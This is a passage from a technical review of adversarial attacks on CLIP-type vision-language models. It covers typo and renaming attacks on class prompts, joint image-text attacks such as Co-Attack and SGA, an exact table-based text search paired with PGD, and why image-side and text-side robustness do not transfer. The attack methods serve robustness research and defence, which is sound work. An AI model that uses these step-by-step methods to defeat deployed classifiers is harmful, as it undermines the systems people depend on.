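Both text attacks need a measure of damage. Zhou and colleagues measure it by the size of the prompt vector's shift, ‖g(t′) − g(t)‖, where g is the text encoder, t the clean prompt and t′ the edited one. But the margin changes by v · Δw, so any part of the shift perpendicular to the image vector v has no effect on the margin.

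Suppose one edit to the cat prompt moves its vector by 0.50 but lowers its similarity to the photograph by only 0.01. Another moves the vector by 0.20 and lowers the similarity by 0.05. An attack that maximises the distance moved chooses the first edit, which reduces the margin from 0.03 to 0.02. The second edit would have reduced it to −0.02 and caused an error.

The difference grows if the attacker edits every prompt. Moving the dog prompt far from its original position may make it fit a cat photograph less well, which helps the model classify the photograph correctly. If the cat prompt's similarity falls from 0.27 to 0.22 and the dog prompt's from 0.24 to 0.20, the margin only shrinks from 0.03 to 0.02. An attacker targeting the margin would instead look for a dog prompt more similar to the photograph.

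The size of the shift limits the possible damage, because |v · Δw| can't exceed ‖Δw‖. If no permitted edit moved the cat prompt by more than 0.02, no edit to that prompt alone could overcome a margin of 0.03. But when Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer to push MS-COCO captions away from their clean versions, one edit lowered the average cosine similarity between the two to 0.56, a distance of about 0.94. The limit is useless for shifts that large, though captions are longer than class names and may behave differently.

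Maximising the shift in the image vector can still work better than attacking the margin when a defence misdirects the margin attack. Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ImageNet images with both objectives. Against the counterattack defence, disrupting the match between image and text left 0.3% accuracy, while moving the image vector left 1.6%. Against CSR, moving the image vector was the stronger attack, leaving 47.6% accuracy compared with 60.1% for disrupting the match. A careful tester runs both attacks and counts an input as robust only if it survives both.

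### Single-attack results for undefended CLIP

The table shows Zhou and colleagues' 2024 results for undefended CLIP ViT-B/32 under 100-step PGD and BERT-Attack. These are historical results for an early, small model. The last column divides accuracy under text attack by clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Share kept under text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
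| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.56% | 9.32% | 79.74% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 62.28% | 4.59% | 37.24% | 60% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 59.46% | 1.93% | 19.67% | 33% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 59.16% | 0.79% | 13.65% | 23% |

On all four datasets, the image attack sets the upper limit on accuracy under a joint attack. This limit is so low that undefended CLIP is a poor model for studying joint attacks. On ImageNet, even a perfect joint attack could lower accuracy by only another 0.79 points.

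In newer tests at the same budget, Nie and colleagues used just ten steps of PGD to reduce CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy from 88.1% to 0.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 63.6% to 1.0% on average over 16 datasets. These results are a reason to repeat the test behind the table's 9.32% with APGD, though they don't prove that figure is too high, because ViT-B/16 is a different model.

### Why more classes make the text attack stronger

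Accuracy under the text attack falls from 37% on CIFAR-100 to 20% on TinyImageNet and 14% on ImageNet, although clean accuracy is nearly the same on all three. The drop therefore can't be due only to the larger datasets being harder to classify without an attack.

One explanation is the number of incorrect classes, since each is another chance for an error if the attacker may edit every prompt. If each independently had a 0.1% chance of overtaking the true class, a photograph would still be classified correctly with a probability of 99% among ten classes, 91% among a hundred and 37% among a thousand. The chances aren't actually independent, because an edit that lowers the true class's similarity makes every incorrect class more likely to overtake it.

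Large class lists also contain more near-synonyms, which leave small margins between classes. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) found that CLIP ranked the correct ImageNet class first for 64.2% of images and among the top five for 89.4%. Some errors came from the wording of the class names. For example, "tusker" can lose to "Asian elephant", which contains the word "elephant".

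Renaming could produce the same trend even if the text encoder understood every word. If BERT-Attack changed "frog" to "lizard" in CIFAR-10, the classifier might still assign photographs of frogs to that class, because none of the other nine names fits better. ImageNet has several kinds of frog, so if "bullfrog" became "lizard" there, the classifier would probably label photographs of bullfrogs "tree frog", a reasonable choice from the edited list. The 13.65% on ImageNet may therefore partly measure how often the attack gave a class the wrong name.

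The four datasets also differ in image size and in how common their class names are. A cleaner test would draw random subsets of 10, 100 and 1,000 classes from ImageNet and use only misspellings that create no new words. If accuracy still fell as sharply, renaming could not be the main cause.

### New names and typing errors without an attacker

Recent studies of class names in image classification have mostly compared legitimate alternatives rather than searching for the most harmful one. In *Beyond Naming Accuracy*, Li and Zhang (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-type model specialised in plants and animals, on photographs from wildlife cameras. With 154 candidate species, accuracy was 34.97% with common names and 34.94% with scientific names. But switching names changed the predicted species in 52.89% of the photographs (weighted by class). In 7.22% only the common name gave the right answer,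 in 7.19% only the scientific name did, and in 38.48% the two names gave different wrong answers.

Comparing average accuracy before and after an edit can hide most of its effect. For a text attack on a shared list of class names, a tester should report how many correct answers the edit made wrong and how many errors it corrected.

Li and Zhang also replaced one class name, "gray four-eyed opossum", with its scientific name. This changed 5.74% of the model's decisions, although none of the photographs had that label. Changing one class name can therefore affect how the model classifies many other species, even when the change wasn't chosen to cause errors.

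Nazim-E-Alam, Rahman and Morol (2026), in *IchthyoNoma*, found similar effects with only seven classes of fish. On one of their two datasets, CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 25.15% with English names, 15.40% with scientific names and 10.96% with local names in Latin script. With BioCLIP 2, changing one scientific name, *Catla catla*, to *Labeo catla*, another name for the same fish, lowered accuracy by 8.58 points on one dataset, where that fish appears in 16% of the photographs. Another variant, *Gibelion catla*, raised accuracy by 5.14 points on the second dataset. These changes keep the meaning, so they come closer to a fair text attack than replacing "cat" with "dog".

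With some class names, accuracy is already so low that an attack can barely reduce it. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that CLIP reached only 3% accuracy on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, when the classes had scientific names, apparently because the text encoder had not learned what most of them meant.

Evidence on typing errors comes mainly from retrieval. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* tested seven CLIP-type models, which ranked about a million video frames for each of 190 search queries and for altered versions of each query. The study measured instability on a scale where 0 means an unchanged ranking and higher values mean less overlap, with most weight on the top results. The estimated baseline on this scale was 0.568. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the rankings more than typos did, and changes in letter case had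 no effect on most models.

The study also divided instability by the distance the query's vector had moved. By this measure, the models were most oversensitive to trivial edits, such as an added full stop. Larger shifts generally went with larger changes in ranking, but how strongly varied between models. This supports using the shift as a rough guide when choosing text edits, but errors still need to be measured.

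These figures don't translate into classification accuracy. In retrieval, the model compares one edited query with a million frames, many of them almost equally good matches, so a slight shift can reorder them. In classification, it compares one image with a limited number of class prompts, and the same shift changes the answer only if it exceeds the margin between the two best-matching prompts.

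## Combining the two attacks

The simplest joint attack runs an image attack and a text attack independently, then gives the classifier both the altered image and the altered class names. This can do less damage than the image attack alone, because an edit to a class name may move its prompt vector in a direction that offsets the effect of the pixel changes. To prevent this, at least one attack has to use the other's result.

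### Separate, text-first and alternating attacks

A separate attack runs the image search and the text search independently. Zhou and colleagues' joint attack on zero-shot classification works this way, using PGD to change the pixels and BERT-Attack to change the words.

A text-first attack edits the prompts, then computes the pixel change against the edited prompts. On a classifier, this only requires using the edited prompts' vectors and probabilities in the PGD gradient. The image attack then pushes the image toward whichever wrong class is closest after the edits, which may not be the one that was closest before them. But the text search still doesn't account for where the pixel change will move the image's embedding.

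An alternating attack changes the pixels, searches for better text edits given the new image, and repeats. This takes more compute because every round needs another text search.

### Attacks that add up and attacks that cancel

A made-up example in two dimensions, where an angle describes each vector, shows how the attacks interact. The image is at 0°, the true prompt at 20° and a single rival prompt at −50°. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so the classifier picks the prompt closer in angle to the image. The boundary between the two answers is halfway between the prompts, at −15°, and the classifier gets the answer wrong if the image moves below that angle.

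| Case | Image | True prompt | Rival | Boundary | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0° | 20° | −50° | −15° | 0.30 | right |
| Image moved | −10° | 20° | −50° | −15° | 0.10 | right |
| True prompt moved | 0° | 40° | −50° | −5° | 0.12 | right |
| Both moved | −10° | 40° | −50° | −5° | −0.12 | wrong |
| Image moved further | −20° | 20° | −50° | −15° | −0.10 | wrong |
| Same image, rival moved | −20° | 20° | −80° | −30° | 0.27 | right |
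| Same image, true prompt moved | −20° | −25° | −50° | −37.5° | 0.13 | right |

Moving the image to −10° alone leaves it just short of the boundary, and moving the true prompt to 40° alone brings the boundary closer to the image but not past it. Together, the two changes cause an error and reduce the margin by more than the sum of their separate effects. The image attack alone reduces the margin by 0.20 and the text attack alone by 0.17, which would add up to a margin of −0.07, but the actual margin is −0.12. The extra −0.05 comes from the term Δv · Δw, which helps the attacker here.

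Suppose the attacker can move the image to −20°, far enough for the image attack to succeed alone. If a text attack then pushes the rival to −80°, the boundary moves to −30° and the classifier is right again. A text attack that only maximises the distance a prompt moves could easily do this, because −80° and −20° are both 30° from the rival's clean position, but only −20° brings it closer to the image.

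Testing the text edits on the clean image wouldn't always reveal the problem. Moving the true prompt to −25° lowers the clean image's margin slightly, from 0.30 to 0.26, so the edit looks like a weak but working attack. But it also puts the true prompt only 5° from the attacked image.

An image attack cannot always make up for an earlier bad text edit. With the rival at −80°, the image has to move more than 30° to cause an error, compared with 15° on the clean list. A text-first attack that can move the image by only 20° therefore fails, although the image attack alone would have succeeded.

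Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and the angles between them are larger. For example, a similarity of 0.27 corresponds to about 74°. Because so many directions are perpendicular to the image vector, text edits chosen without the image may more often have little effect on the similarity than undo the image attack.

### Co-Attack

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, warned that independent attacks on the image and text can conflict, which they called a "1+1<1 effect". They gave an example from visual entailment, where a model decides whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. They attacked ALBEF, which merges the image and the sentence into one joint vector. Changing only the image turned "entailment" into "contradiction", but the attack failed when they also changed the sentence independently.

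In ALBEF, changing either the image or the text moves the same joint vector, so the two movements can point in opposite directions. When Zhang, Yi and Sang computed the two changes independently, the angle between the movements ranged from 0° to 180°. Their coordinated method, Co-Attack, kept it mostly below 90°. CLIP has separate image and text vectors, which start out as a matching pair. The attacker wants to drive them apart, so the two movements should point in different directions.

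For CLIP-type models, Co-Attack works as follows:

1. BERT-Attack replaces one token, choosing the edited text t′ whose vector is furthest from that of the original. (The paper refers to its image formula at this point, which looks like a misprint.)
2. With t′ fixed, PGD looks for the image x′ that maximises D(f(x′), f(x)) + α · D(f(x′), g(t′)), where f is the image encoder and g the text encoder.
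3. After ten PGD steps within a budget of 2/255, the attack submits x′ and t′ together.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which normally measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term moves the image vector away from its clean position, and on its own it would be an ordinary image attack. The second term moves the vector away from the edited text. α sets the weight of the second term, and Zhang, Yi and Sang used α = 3. Every positive value they tried made the attack stronger than α = 0, and values from 1 to 5 worked about equally well.

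On CLIP, the coordination goes in only one direction because step 1, the text step, doesn't use the image. This step is the same as in the separate attack of Zhou and colleagues. On ALBEF, the text step measures how far the joint vector moves, so it depends on the clean image.

Zhang, Yi and Sang tested CLIP only on retrieval. They measured how often an attack stopped CLIP ViT-B/16 from ranking a correct caption first for photographs in Flickr30K, a collection of captioned images. The success rate was 19.6% for the text attack, 56.2% for the image attack, 64.0% for the two computed separately and 73.8% for Co-Attack. Computing the two separately beat either attack alone, so any cancellation was too rare to outweigh the benefit of changing both inputs. They also tested ALBEF and a similar model, TCL, on entailment. Against ALBEF, an image-only attack succeeded in 77.30% of cases, an uncoordinated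 joint attack in 70.57% and Co-Attack in 79.27%.

Entailment is a classification task, but the attack edits a sentence about the picture and leaves the three possible answers fixed. Zero-shot classification also needs a different loss, because Co-Attack's loss includes only the text that matches the image, whereas a classifier compares the image with every class prompt. A tester who adapts Co-Attack should therefore use the margin or the cross-entropy over the edited list of class names.

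### Set-level Guidance Attack

In *Set-level Guidance Attack*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) wanted attacks that transfer, meaning that an image and a caption altered to fool one model also fool others. Co-Attack uses one caption per photograph, but a photograph can have many correct captions. About half of the transfer failures the researchers examined happened because the attacked image, though far from the caption used in the attack, was close to another correct caption.

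Their method, SGA, uses about five captions for each photograph and resizes the photograph to five scales, from half to one and a half times its original size. It then takes three steps:

1. It replaces one word in each caption to make the caption as dissimilar as possible to the clean image.
2. It changes the pixels to minimise the total similarity between the image, at all five scales, and all the edited captions.
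3. It goes back to the original caption and looks for a new edit, this time making the caption as dissimilar as possible to the attacked image.

These text edits depend on the image, unlike Co-Attack's text step on CLIP, and the final edit depends on the image the attacker will submit. In the angle example, step 3 would not move the true prompt to −25° when the attacked image is at −20°, because that would make the prompt and the image more similar.

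On Flickr30K, again with CLIP ViT-B/16, Lu and colleagues report success rates of 79.75% for the separate attack, 93.25% for Co-Attack and 99.08% for SGA. Their figure for Co-Attack is well above the 73.8% in the original paper, perhaps because they used smaller PGD steps or counted successes differently. When they computed the attacks on ALBEF and tried them on CLIP, success rates were much lower, at 29.33% for text edits alone, 23.60% for Co-Attack and 33.38% for SGA. Pixel changes that help the text edits on one model may therefore make them less effective on another.

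These tests measured retrieval. Lu and colleagues also tested the attacked images on captioning and visual grounding (locating the part of a picture that a phrase describes), but not on zero-shot classification. If the text were class names, step 3 would also have to make a rival prompt more similar to the image.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision-Language Pre-training Models through Collaborative Multimodal Interaction* that SGA still makes too little use of the image when it edits the text. Their attack collects image gradients during the text search and uses them to guide the changes to both inputs. In retrieval on Flickr30K, its success rate when transferred from ALBEF to three other models was 8 to 17 points higher than that of the best earlier attacks. It also replaces words with others that have similar word vectors, which would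 be risky for class names because it could turn "cat" into "dog".

### Updating both inputs in one loop

Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, put the image search and the text search in the same loop. They attacked visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture. Their attack uses a surrogate, a substitute model that turns the image and the question into a joint vector. A text encoder turns the correct answer into another vector, and the attack tries to make the two dissimilar. Each round has four steps:

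1. The attack keeps a probability for every word at every position of the question, and samples a question from these probabilities.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between the joint vector and the answer's vector.
3. It uses the gradient of this similarity to adjust the word probabilities, with penalties for unnatural wording and for changes in meaning.
4. It uses the same similarity to adjust the pixels, within a budget of 8/255.

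Working with probabilities makes the text search continuous, so gradients can guide it as they guide the pixel search. Both updates in a round use the same sampled question and the same image, so neither reflects the other's change until the next round. A strictly alternating attack would recompute the similarity after the text update.

With 1,000 examples from each dataset, Ramesh Babu and colleagues fooled the question-answering model ViLT in 94.3% of cases, compared with 35.13% for Co-Attack. For another model, BLIP, the rates were 91.0% and 14.24%. They report smaller gains on visual reasoning, with 73.32% against 40.04% for ViLT. These comparisons don't show how much the shared loop contributed, because the surrogate and the text search also differed from those of Co-Attack. The penalties discourage changes in meaning but don't rule them out.

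Of the four attacks in the table, only the separate one comes with results for zero-shot classification.

| Attack | Text search uses | Image search uses | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, joint attack | No image | Clean prompts | Zero-shot classification |
| Co-Attack on CLIP | No image | Edited text | Retrieval |
| Co-Attack on ALBEF and TCL | Clean image | Edited text | Retrieval, entailment |
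| SGA | Clean image, then attacked image | Edited captions | Retrieval, with attacked images reused for captioning and grounding |
| Ramesh Babu and colleagues | Current image | Current question | Question answering, visual reasoning |

Zhou and colleagues did run Co-Attack too, but on retrieval.

### An exact text step for class names

Class prompts are short enough that an attacker can try every edit, so an exact search can replace any of these text searches. The method below is derived from the classifier's formula, not from experiments.

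Let B(k) be the set of permitted versions of prompt k, including the unedited one, and let w(k, b) be the vector of version b. If the attacker may edit each prompt independently, and differently for each image, the earlier formula for the lowest margin of a fixed image becomes, for an image vector v with true class y,

M(v) = min[b ∈ B(y)] v · w(y, b) − max[j ≠ y] max[b ∈ B(j)] v · w(j, b).

The vectors w(k, b) do not depend on the image, so the text encoder needs to process each version only once. The tester can store the vectors in a table and reuse them for every image.

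The table is small enough to build. The prompt "a photo of a cat" has 16 characters, counting spaces, which gives 33 slots by the method Abad Rocamora and colleagues use for Charmer. A standard English keyboard has 95 printable characters, including the space, so an attacker can write a character into a slot in 33 × 95 = 3,135 ways. The 16 possible deletions bring the total to roughly 3,150 single edits. A few leave the prompt unchanged or produce the same text as another edit, so 3,119 different strings remain.

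The same template gives about 35,000 edited prompts for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A thousand classes with prompts of this length would give about 3.15 million. Storing one vector for each, at 512 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, would take about 3.2 GB. With two edits per prompt, there are roughly 5 million versions per class, so the exact method is practical mainly for one edit, or for two edits on a short list of classes.

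Before encoding the table, the tester should remove edits that change the meaning, for example with the rule against new English words. The tester can also apply the rule that each edited name must stay closest in spelling to its own original at this stage. Both rules apply to one name at a time, so the attacker can still choose each name's edit independently.

In the angle example, suppose edits can put the true prompt at 0°, 20° or 40° and the rival at −20°, −50° or −80°. For the clean image at 0°, the exact step chooses 40° for the true prompt and −20° for the rival. The margin is then 0.77 − 0.94 = −0.17, so the classifier mislabels the image even though its pixels are unchanged. An attack that maximises the distance moved could equally have chosen 0° for the true prompt or −80° for the rival.

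PGD can use the table at every step:

1. The image encoder turns the current image into the vector v.
2. A matrix multiplication gives the similarity of v to every vector in the table. The attack selects the version of the true prompt with the lowest similarity and the rival version with the highest.
3. The attack takes a PGD step that lowers the margin between these two prompts.
4. If the new image has the lowest worst margin M(v) so far, the attack saves it together with its edited prompts.

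For the CIFAR-10 table, step 2 takes about 18 million multiplications, while one run of even a small CLIP image encoder takes several billion. The text search therefore adds almost no computation to PGD once the table exists.

This attack alternates between text and image, and the text step always finds the optimal edits for the current image. When one pair of edits is clearly the worst, M equals the margin for that pair, so a small enough PGD step lowers M. But PGD can still miss the worst image, and the worst pair may change from step to step and make the pixel values oscillate. Smaller steps should reduce the oscillation, as should finishing with a separate PGD run against each of several promising prompt lists, keeping the list fixed during each run.

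The exact text step also keeps the two attacks from cancelling each other. Because the table includes the unedited prompts, choosing from it can't raise an image's margin. For example, when the image is at −20°, the attack would never choose −80° for the rival, because even the clean position of −50° is better for the attacker. A tester can therefore run an ordinary image attack and then apply the exact text step once to the final images. This joint attack is at least as strong as the image attack alone on every photograph.

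Other rules for the attacker require changes to the method:

- If the budget allows one edit for the whole list, the attacker has to choose between the true prompt and a rival. The worst margin is the lower of two values: the lowest similarity of an edited true prompt minus the highest clean rival, or the clean true prompt minus the highest edited rival.
- If the classifier averages many templates, each entry in the table is the average vector for one spelling of the name. The table gets no larger, but with 80 templates the text encoder has to process 80 prompts for each entry.
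- If all photographs share one list, the formula for M no longer applies. One version of "cat" has to serve as the true prompt for cats and as a rival for dogs. Ten classes with about 3,500 versions each allow some 10³⁵ lists, so the attacker needs a heuristic search, although the table still makes it cheap to score each candidate list.

### Image attacks tied to one wording

A change in wording can weaken an image attack even when nobody chose the words for that purpose. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, took images from six animal classes of ImageNet and used PGD to lower each image's similarity to a single template for its class. They then measured the similarity of the clean and attacked images to the same class in three ways:

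- With the original template, similarity fell for 100% of the attacked images.
- With descriptions from a language model, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill", it fell for 64.8%.
- With a method that compares such descriptions with separate patches of the image, it fell for 28.6%.

Some attacked images matched the richer descriptions better than the clean images did. The whole-image result, 64.8%, is better evidence about the effect of wording, because the patch method changes how the model processes the image as well as the text.

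These percentages don't measure how often the classifier was wrong. An image can match its true class less well and still be classified correctly, or match it better and still be misclassified because its similarity to another class rose more. The test also covered only six classes and replaced the template with full descriptions, so it doesn't show how often a single typing error would have the same effect.

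The geometry of the margin can explain how a text edit undoes an image attack: the edit changes the comparison that the attack was meant to disrupt. An image attack shifts the image vector by Δv, against the difference between two prompt vectors, d = w(true) − w(rival). Different wording replaces d with a new difference d′, so the same shift changes the margin by Δv · d′. Suppose Δv points exactly opposite to d, and d′ has the same length as d. The shift then loses half its effect if d′ is 60° from d, has no effect at 90°, and raises the margin beyond 90°.

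Zhang, Huang and colleagues responded by attacking each image against several descriptions of its class and fine-tuning the image encoder on the attacked images. They used five descriptions per class and tested the model on 15 datasets they hadn't trained it on. Under 100 steps of PGD at 1/255, mean robust accuracy was 35.35%, compared with 31.50% for the best earlier method in their comparison. Under AutoAttack, the lead shrank from 3.85 points to 1.17 (30.06% against 28.89%). In both tests, they attacked only the images.

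Using more descriptions didn't steadily improve robustness. Average robust accuracy over four datasets, including the training dataset, was 50.26% with one description per class, 43.87% with three, 53.21% with five and 45.11% with ten. Zhang, Huang and colleagues don't explain this pattern, so it is hard to predict how many descriptions would work best for another model.

Their attack lowers the average similarity to the descriptions. For M descriptions with vectors w(1), …, w(M), this average is

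(1/M) · [v · w(1) + … + v · w(M)] = v · w̄,

where w̄ is the mean of the vectors. The attack therefore still aims at a single vector, and the image may end up far from the average but close to one of the descriptions. The same is true of SGA's image step, which adds up the similarities to all the edited captions. If the operator picks the wording after the attacker has changed the image, the attacker should instead lower the highest similarity to any likely description of the true class. In a joint attack, the attacker picks the wording too, and needs only one permitted version of the true prompt that fits the image badly.

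## Why robustness in one input does not carry over to the other

Training an image encoder to resist attack limits how far a pixel change can move the image vector. Editing a class name moves a prompt vector, and only the text encoder determines how far. Defending one encoder therefore does not reduce how far an attacker can move the other encoder's vector. Two defences that each withstand attacks on a single input can still fail when both inputs are attacked together.

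### Which encoder controls which loss

Suppose an attack shifts the image vector v by Δv and a prompt vector w by Δw. Their similarity changes by

(v + Δv) · (w + Δw) − v · w = Δv · w + v · Δw + Δv · Δw.

The term Δv · w is the effect of the image attack alone, and v · Δw is the effect of the text attack alone. Image-side training makes Δv small, which shrinks Δv · w and Δv · Δw but does not reduce v · Δw. That term would stay the same size even if no pixel change could alter the image encoder's output.

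Schlarmann and colleagues prove a bound that covers only changes to the image vector. If fine-tuning moves an image's vector by a distance D (before the model scales vectors to length one), its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2D/L, where L is the length of the longer of the original and fine-tuned vectors. They use this to show that fine-tuning preserves clean accuracy if it barely moves the vectors of clean images. The same inequality holds for any two image vectors, so it also limits how much a pixel attack can change the similarity. Both uses require a fixed text vector, so the bound no longer applies once someone edits the class name.

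### What two robust encoders guarantee together

Let a be the furthest that any permitted pixel change can move the image vector, and b the furthest that any permitted edit can move a prompt vector, with all vectors at length one. Let d = w(true) − w(rival), with length |d|. If the attacker changes everything, the margin changes by

Δv · d + (v + Δv) · Δd,

where Δd = Δw(true) − Δw(rival). The attacked image vector v + Δv still has length one, and Δd is at most 2b long. Therefore

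margin lost ≤ a|d| + 2b.

An image attack alone can reduce the margin by at most a|d|, and a text attack alone by at most 2b. A joint attack can reduce it by at most the sum of the two, and the interaction term Δv · Δw does not raise this limit. A photograph is safe from every joint attack within the two budgets if its margin over each rival class is larger than this sum. If the attacker may edit only one of the two prompts, b replaces 2b.

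Suppose again that the cat photograph matches the cat prompt better than the dog prompt by a margin of 0.03, and that the two prompts have a similarity of 0.9, so |d| is about 0.45. Suppose also that image-side training achieves a = 0.04 and text-side training achieves b = 0.008. These values of a and b are invented and are far better than real encoders achieve.

| Attack | Largest possible loss | Lowest possible margin |
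|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Text only | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Both | 0.034 | −0.004 |

Each defence is enough against the attack it was built for, but the two together are not enough against both attacks at once. The bound is slightly pessimistic, but some shifts within these limits do bring the margin down to about −0.003. This does not establish whether any actual pixels and letters produce those shifts.

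The losses add up only if both attacks favour the same rival. If the pixel changes push the image towards "dog" while the text edits raise the similarity of "truck", neither rival may overtake "cat". Against two robust encoders, targeting the same rival is probably the main benefit of coordination, because the interaction term becomes tiny. In the example, that term can't exceed 0.04 × 0.016, or about 0.0006. Against undefended encoders, the shifts are much larger, so the interaction term can matter as much as the other terms.

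In real text encoders, b is far above 0.008, even after robust training. In the caption test by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, editing one character lowered the average similarity to 0.56 with the standard text encoder and to 0.87 with their robust one. A similarity of 0.87 corresponds to a distance of about 0.52, so 2b would be more than 30 times the margin in the example. Captions aren't class names, but the gap is so large that the bound can't explain the robust accuracy these encoders achieve. That accuracy must come from shifts that mostly point in harmless directions, which leaves plenty of room for an attacker who searches for the harmful direction.

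Robust training also reduced the shift proportionally more for images than for text. For images attacked at 2/255, the distance between the attacked image's vector and the original encoder's clean vector fell by nearly three quarters, from about 28 to 7.5. For news items with one edited character, it fell by less than a third, from about 9.1 to 6.5. (These are square roots of the squared distances that Abad Rocamora and colleagues report.) The absolute distances aren't comparable between images and text, because the raw vectors have different lengths.

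### Four combinations of encoders

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested how much each robust encoder helps by replacing neither, one or both of the encoders in CLIP ViT-L/14 with robust versions. The robust encoders need no further training to work in the model because each was trained to produce vectors close to those of the encoder it replaces. The image attack had a budget of 2/255, and the text attack could change one character.

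| Robust encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, image attack | AG-News, clean | AG-News, text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Making the text encoder robust does not improve accuracy on ImageNet under image attack, and making the image encoder robust does not improve accuracy on AG-News under text attack. The same holds for two larger models, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14. With only the text encoder made robust, both still score 0.0% under image attack. With only the image encoder made robust, accuracy under text attack falls from 37.6% to 37.5% in one and from 35.8% to 32.9% in the other.

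Accuracy under text attack is higher in the last row, where both encoders are robust, than with the robust text encoder alone (63.2% versus 60.1%), because the robust image encoder happens to raise clean accuracy on AG-News by about four points. The model keeps 81% of its clean accuracy under text attack in both cases, compared with 60% when neither encoder is robust and 57% when only the image encoder is.

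On AG-News, the news item is the input and pictures stand for the topics, so the image encoder supplies the classifier's weights. The ImageNet and AG-News tests therefore both attack the input and leave the weights clean. Attacking the weights would require editing the class names on ImageNet or altering the topic pictures on AG-News.

The two attacks are never applied to the same classification, so multiplying the 46.0% accuracy on ImageNet by the 63.2% on AG-News would not measure accuracy under a joint attack. The 46.0% is an upper limit on accuracy under a joint attack on ImageNet with the same pixel budget, but the AG-News result does not lower that limit.

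Another test in the same paper replaces the topic pictures with phrases such as "Business News", which removes the image encoder. Editing one character lowers accuracy from 54.8% to 17.9% with the standard text encoder and from 53.5% to 34.7% with the robust one. Clean accuracy is nearly the same for both, so the gain in robustness comes from the text encoder.

### Training on one attack and testing with the other

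Zhou and colleagues provide a more direct test, because their attacks concern the same image classification task. Their training method combines one loss that matches attacked images with clean class prompts and another that matches clean images with attacked prompts. In an ablation, they trained CLIP ViT-B/32 with each loss alone and then ran all three attacks.

On ImageNet, training on attacked images raised accuracy under image attack from 0.79% to 32.64% but left accuracy under text attack almost unchanged (13.65% before, 13.42% after). Training on attacked prompts raised accuracy under text attack to 50.75%, but accuracy under image attack reached only 3.14%. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model in their main experiments, so training on attacked images probably updated the text encoder too. The encoder still didn't become robust to text attacks, presumably because it wasn't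 trained on attacked prompts.

The image-trained model scored 9.93% under the joint attack, less than a third of its accuracy under the image attack alone. Testing it only with altered images would have badly overestimated its robustness. The text-trained model scored 8.01% under the joint attack but only 3.14% under the image attack alone, so its joint figure is too high. The text edits were computed separately, and some of them evidently undid the image attack.

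Robustness seems to carry over on the smaller CIFAR datasets, where image-side training raised accuracy under text attack by 7 points on CIFAR-10 and nearly 11 on CIFAR-100. But Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on each dataset with clean images and clean prompts, which provides a useful control. The table shows accuracy under the attack that each kind of training left out.

| Dataset | Text attack: no training | Text attack: clean training | Text attack: image-side training | Image attack: no training | Image attack: clean training | Image attack: text-side training |
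|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.74% | 96.21% | 86.75% | 9.32% | 63.93% | 28.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.24% | 62.28% | 47.96% | 4.59% | 6.53% | 9.90% |
| TinyImageNet | 19.67% | 29.96% | 16.34% | 1.93% | 4.55% | 0.92% |
| ImageNet | 13.65% | 17.61% | 13.42% | 0.79% | 3.88% | 3.14% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, clean fine-tuning (without any attack) helped more than training against the other attack. The exception is CIFAR-100 under image attack. Clean fine-tuning protected the text encoder better than image-side training did, so there is little reason to credit image-side training with that protection.

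Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning adapts the model to the dataset, which improves its general robustness on that dataset. Larger margins may explain this. A model can survive an attack because its vectors move less or because its margins were larger to begin with. Fine-tuning on ten classes moves those ten prompts and their images further from the wrong matches, so the same shift in a prompt vector causes fewer errors even if the encoder itself is no steadier.

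The changes in clean accuracy fit this explanation. Image-side training raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (from 88.56% to 93.42%) and CIFAR-100 (from 62.28% to 70.23%), the two datasets where accuracy under text attack also rose. It lowered clean accuracy on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, where accuracy under text attack fell slightly.

The benefit should then disappear on datasets that the model hasn't adapted to, and it did. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned models on ImageNet and also tested them on 14 other datasets. TeCoA, an established method that trains on attacked images and clean prompts, had no higher average accuracy under text attack than CLIP without fine-tuning, regardless of the amount of training data. Changes in accuracy under text attack roughly followed changes in clean accuracy.

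The single-loss runs in the table may not have had the best training settings. In a separately tuned run, TeCoA reached 25.09% on TinyImageNet and 15.84% on ImageNet under text attack, somewhat above untrained CLIP, but it stayed below clean fine-tuning on all four datasets. The 63.93% on CIFAR-10 under image attack after clean training is also doubtful, because networks trained without attacked images rarely resist a strong image attack this well. That result came from the PGD attack whose step was as large as its whole budget, so APGD might well find many more errors.

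Training against image attacks can even reduce robustness to text attacks. When Zhou and colleagues added the image-side loss to the text-side loss on ImageNet, accuracy under text attack fell from 50.75% to 41.34%, although clean accuracy rose from 51.54% to 67.79%. They conclude that matching attacked images with clean prompts weakens the defence against text attacks.

### Words written in the picture

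A typographic attack uses words but leaves the class names unchanged. The attacker places a misleading word in the scene or adds it to the image file. For example, a note with the word "taxi" next to a clock can make CLIP label the image "taxi".

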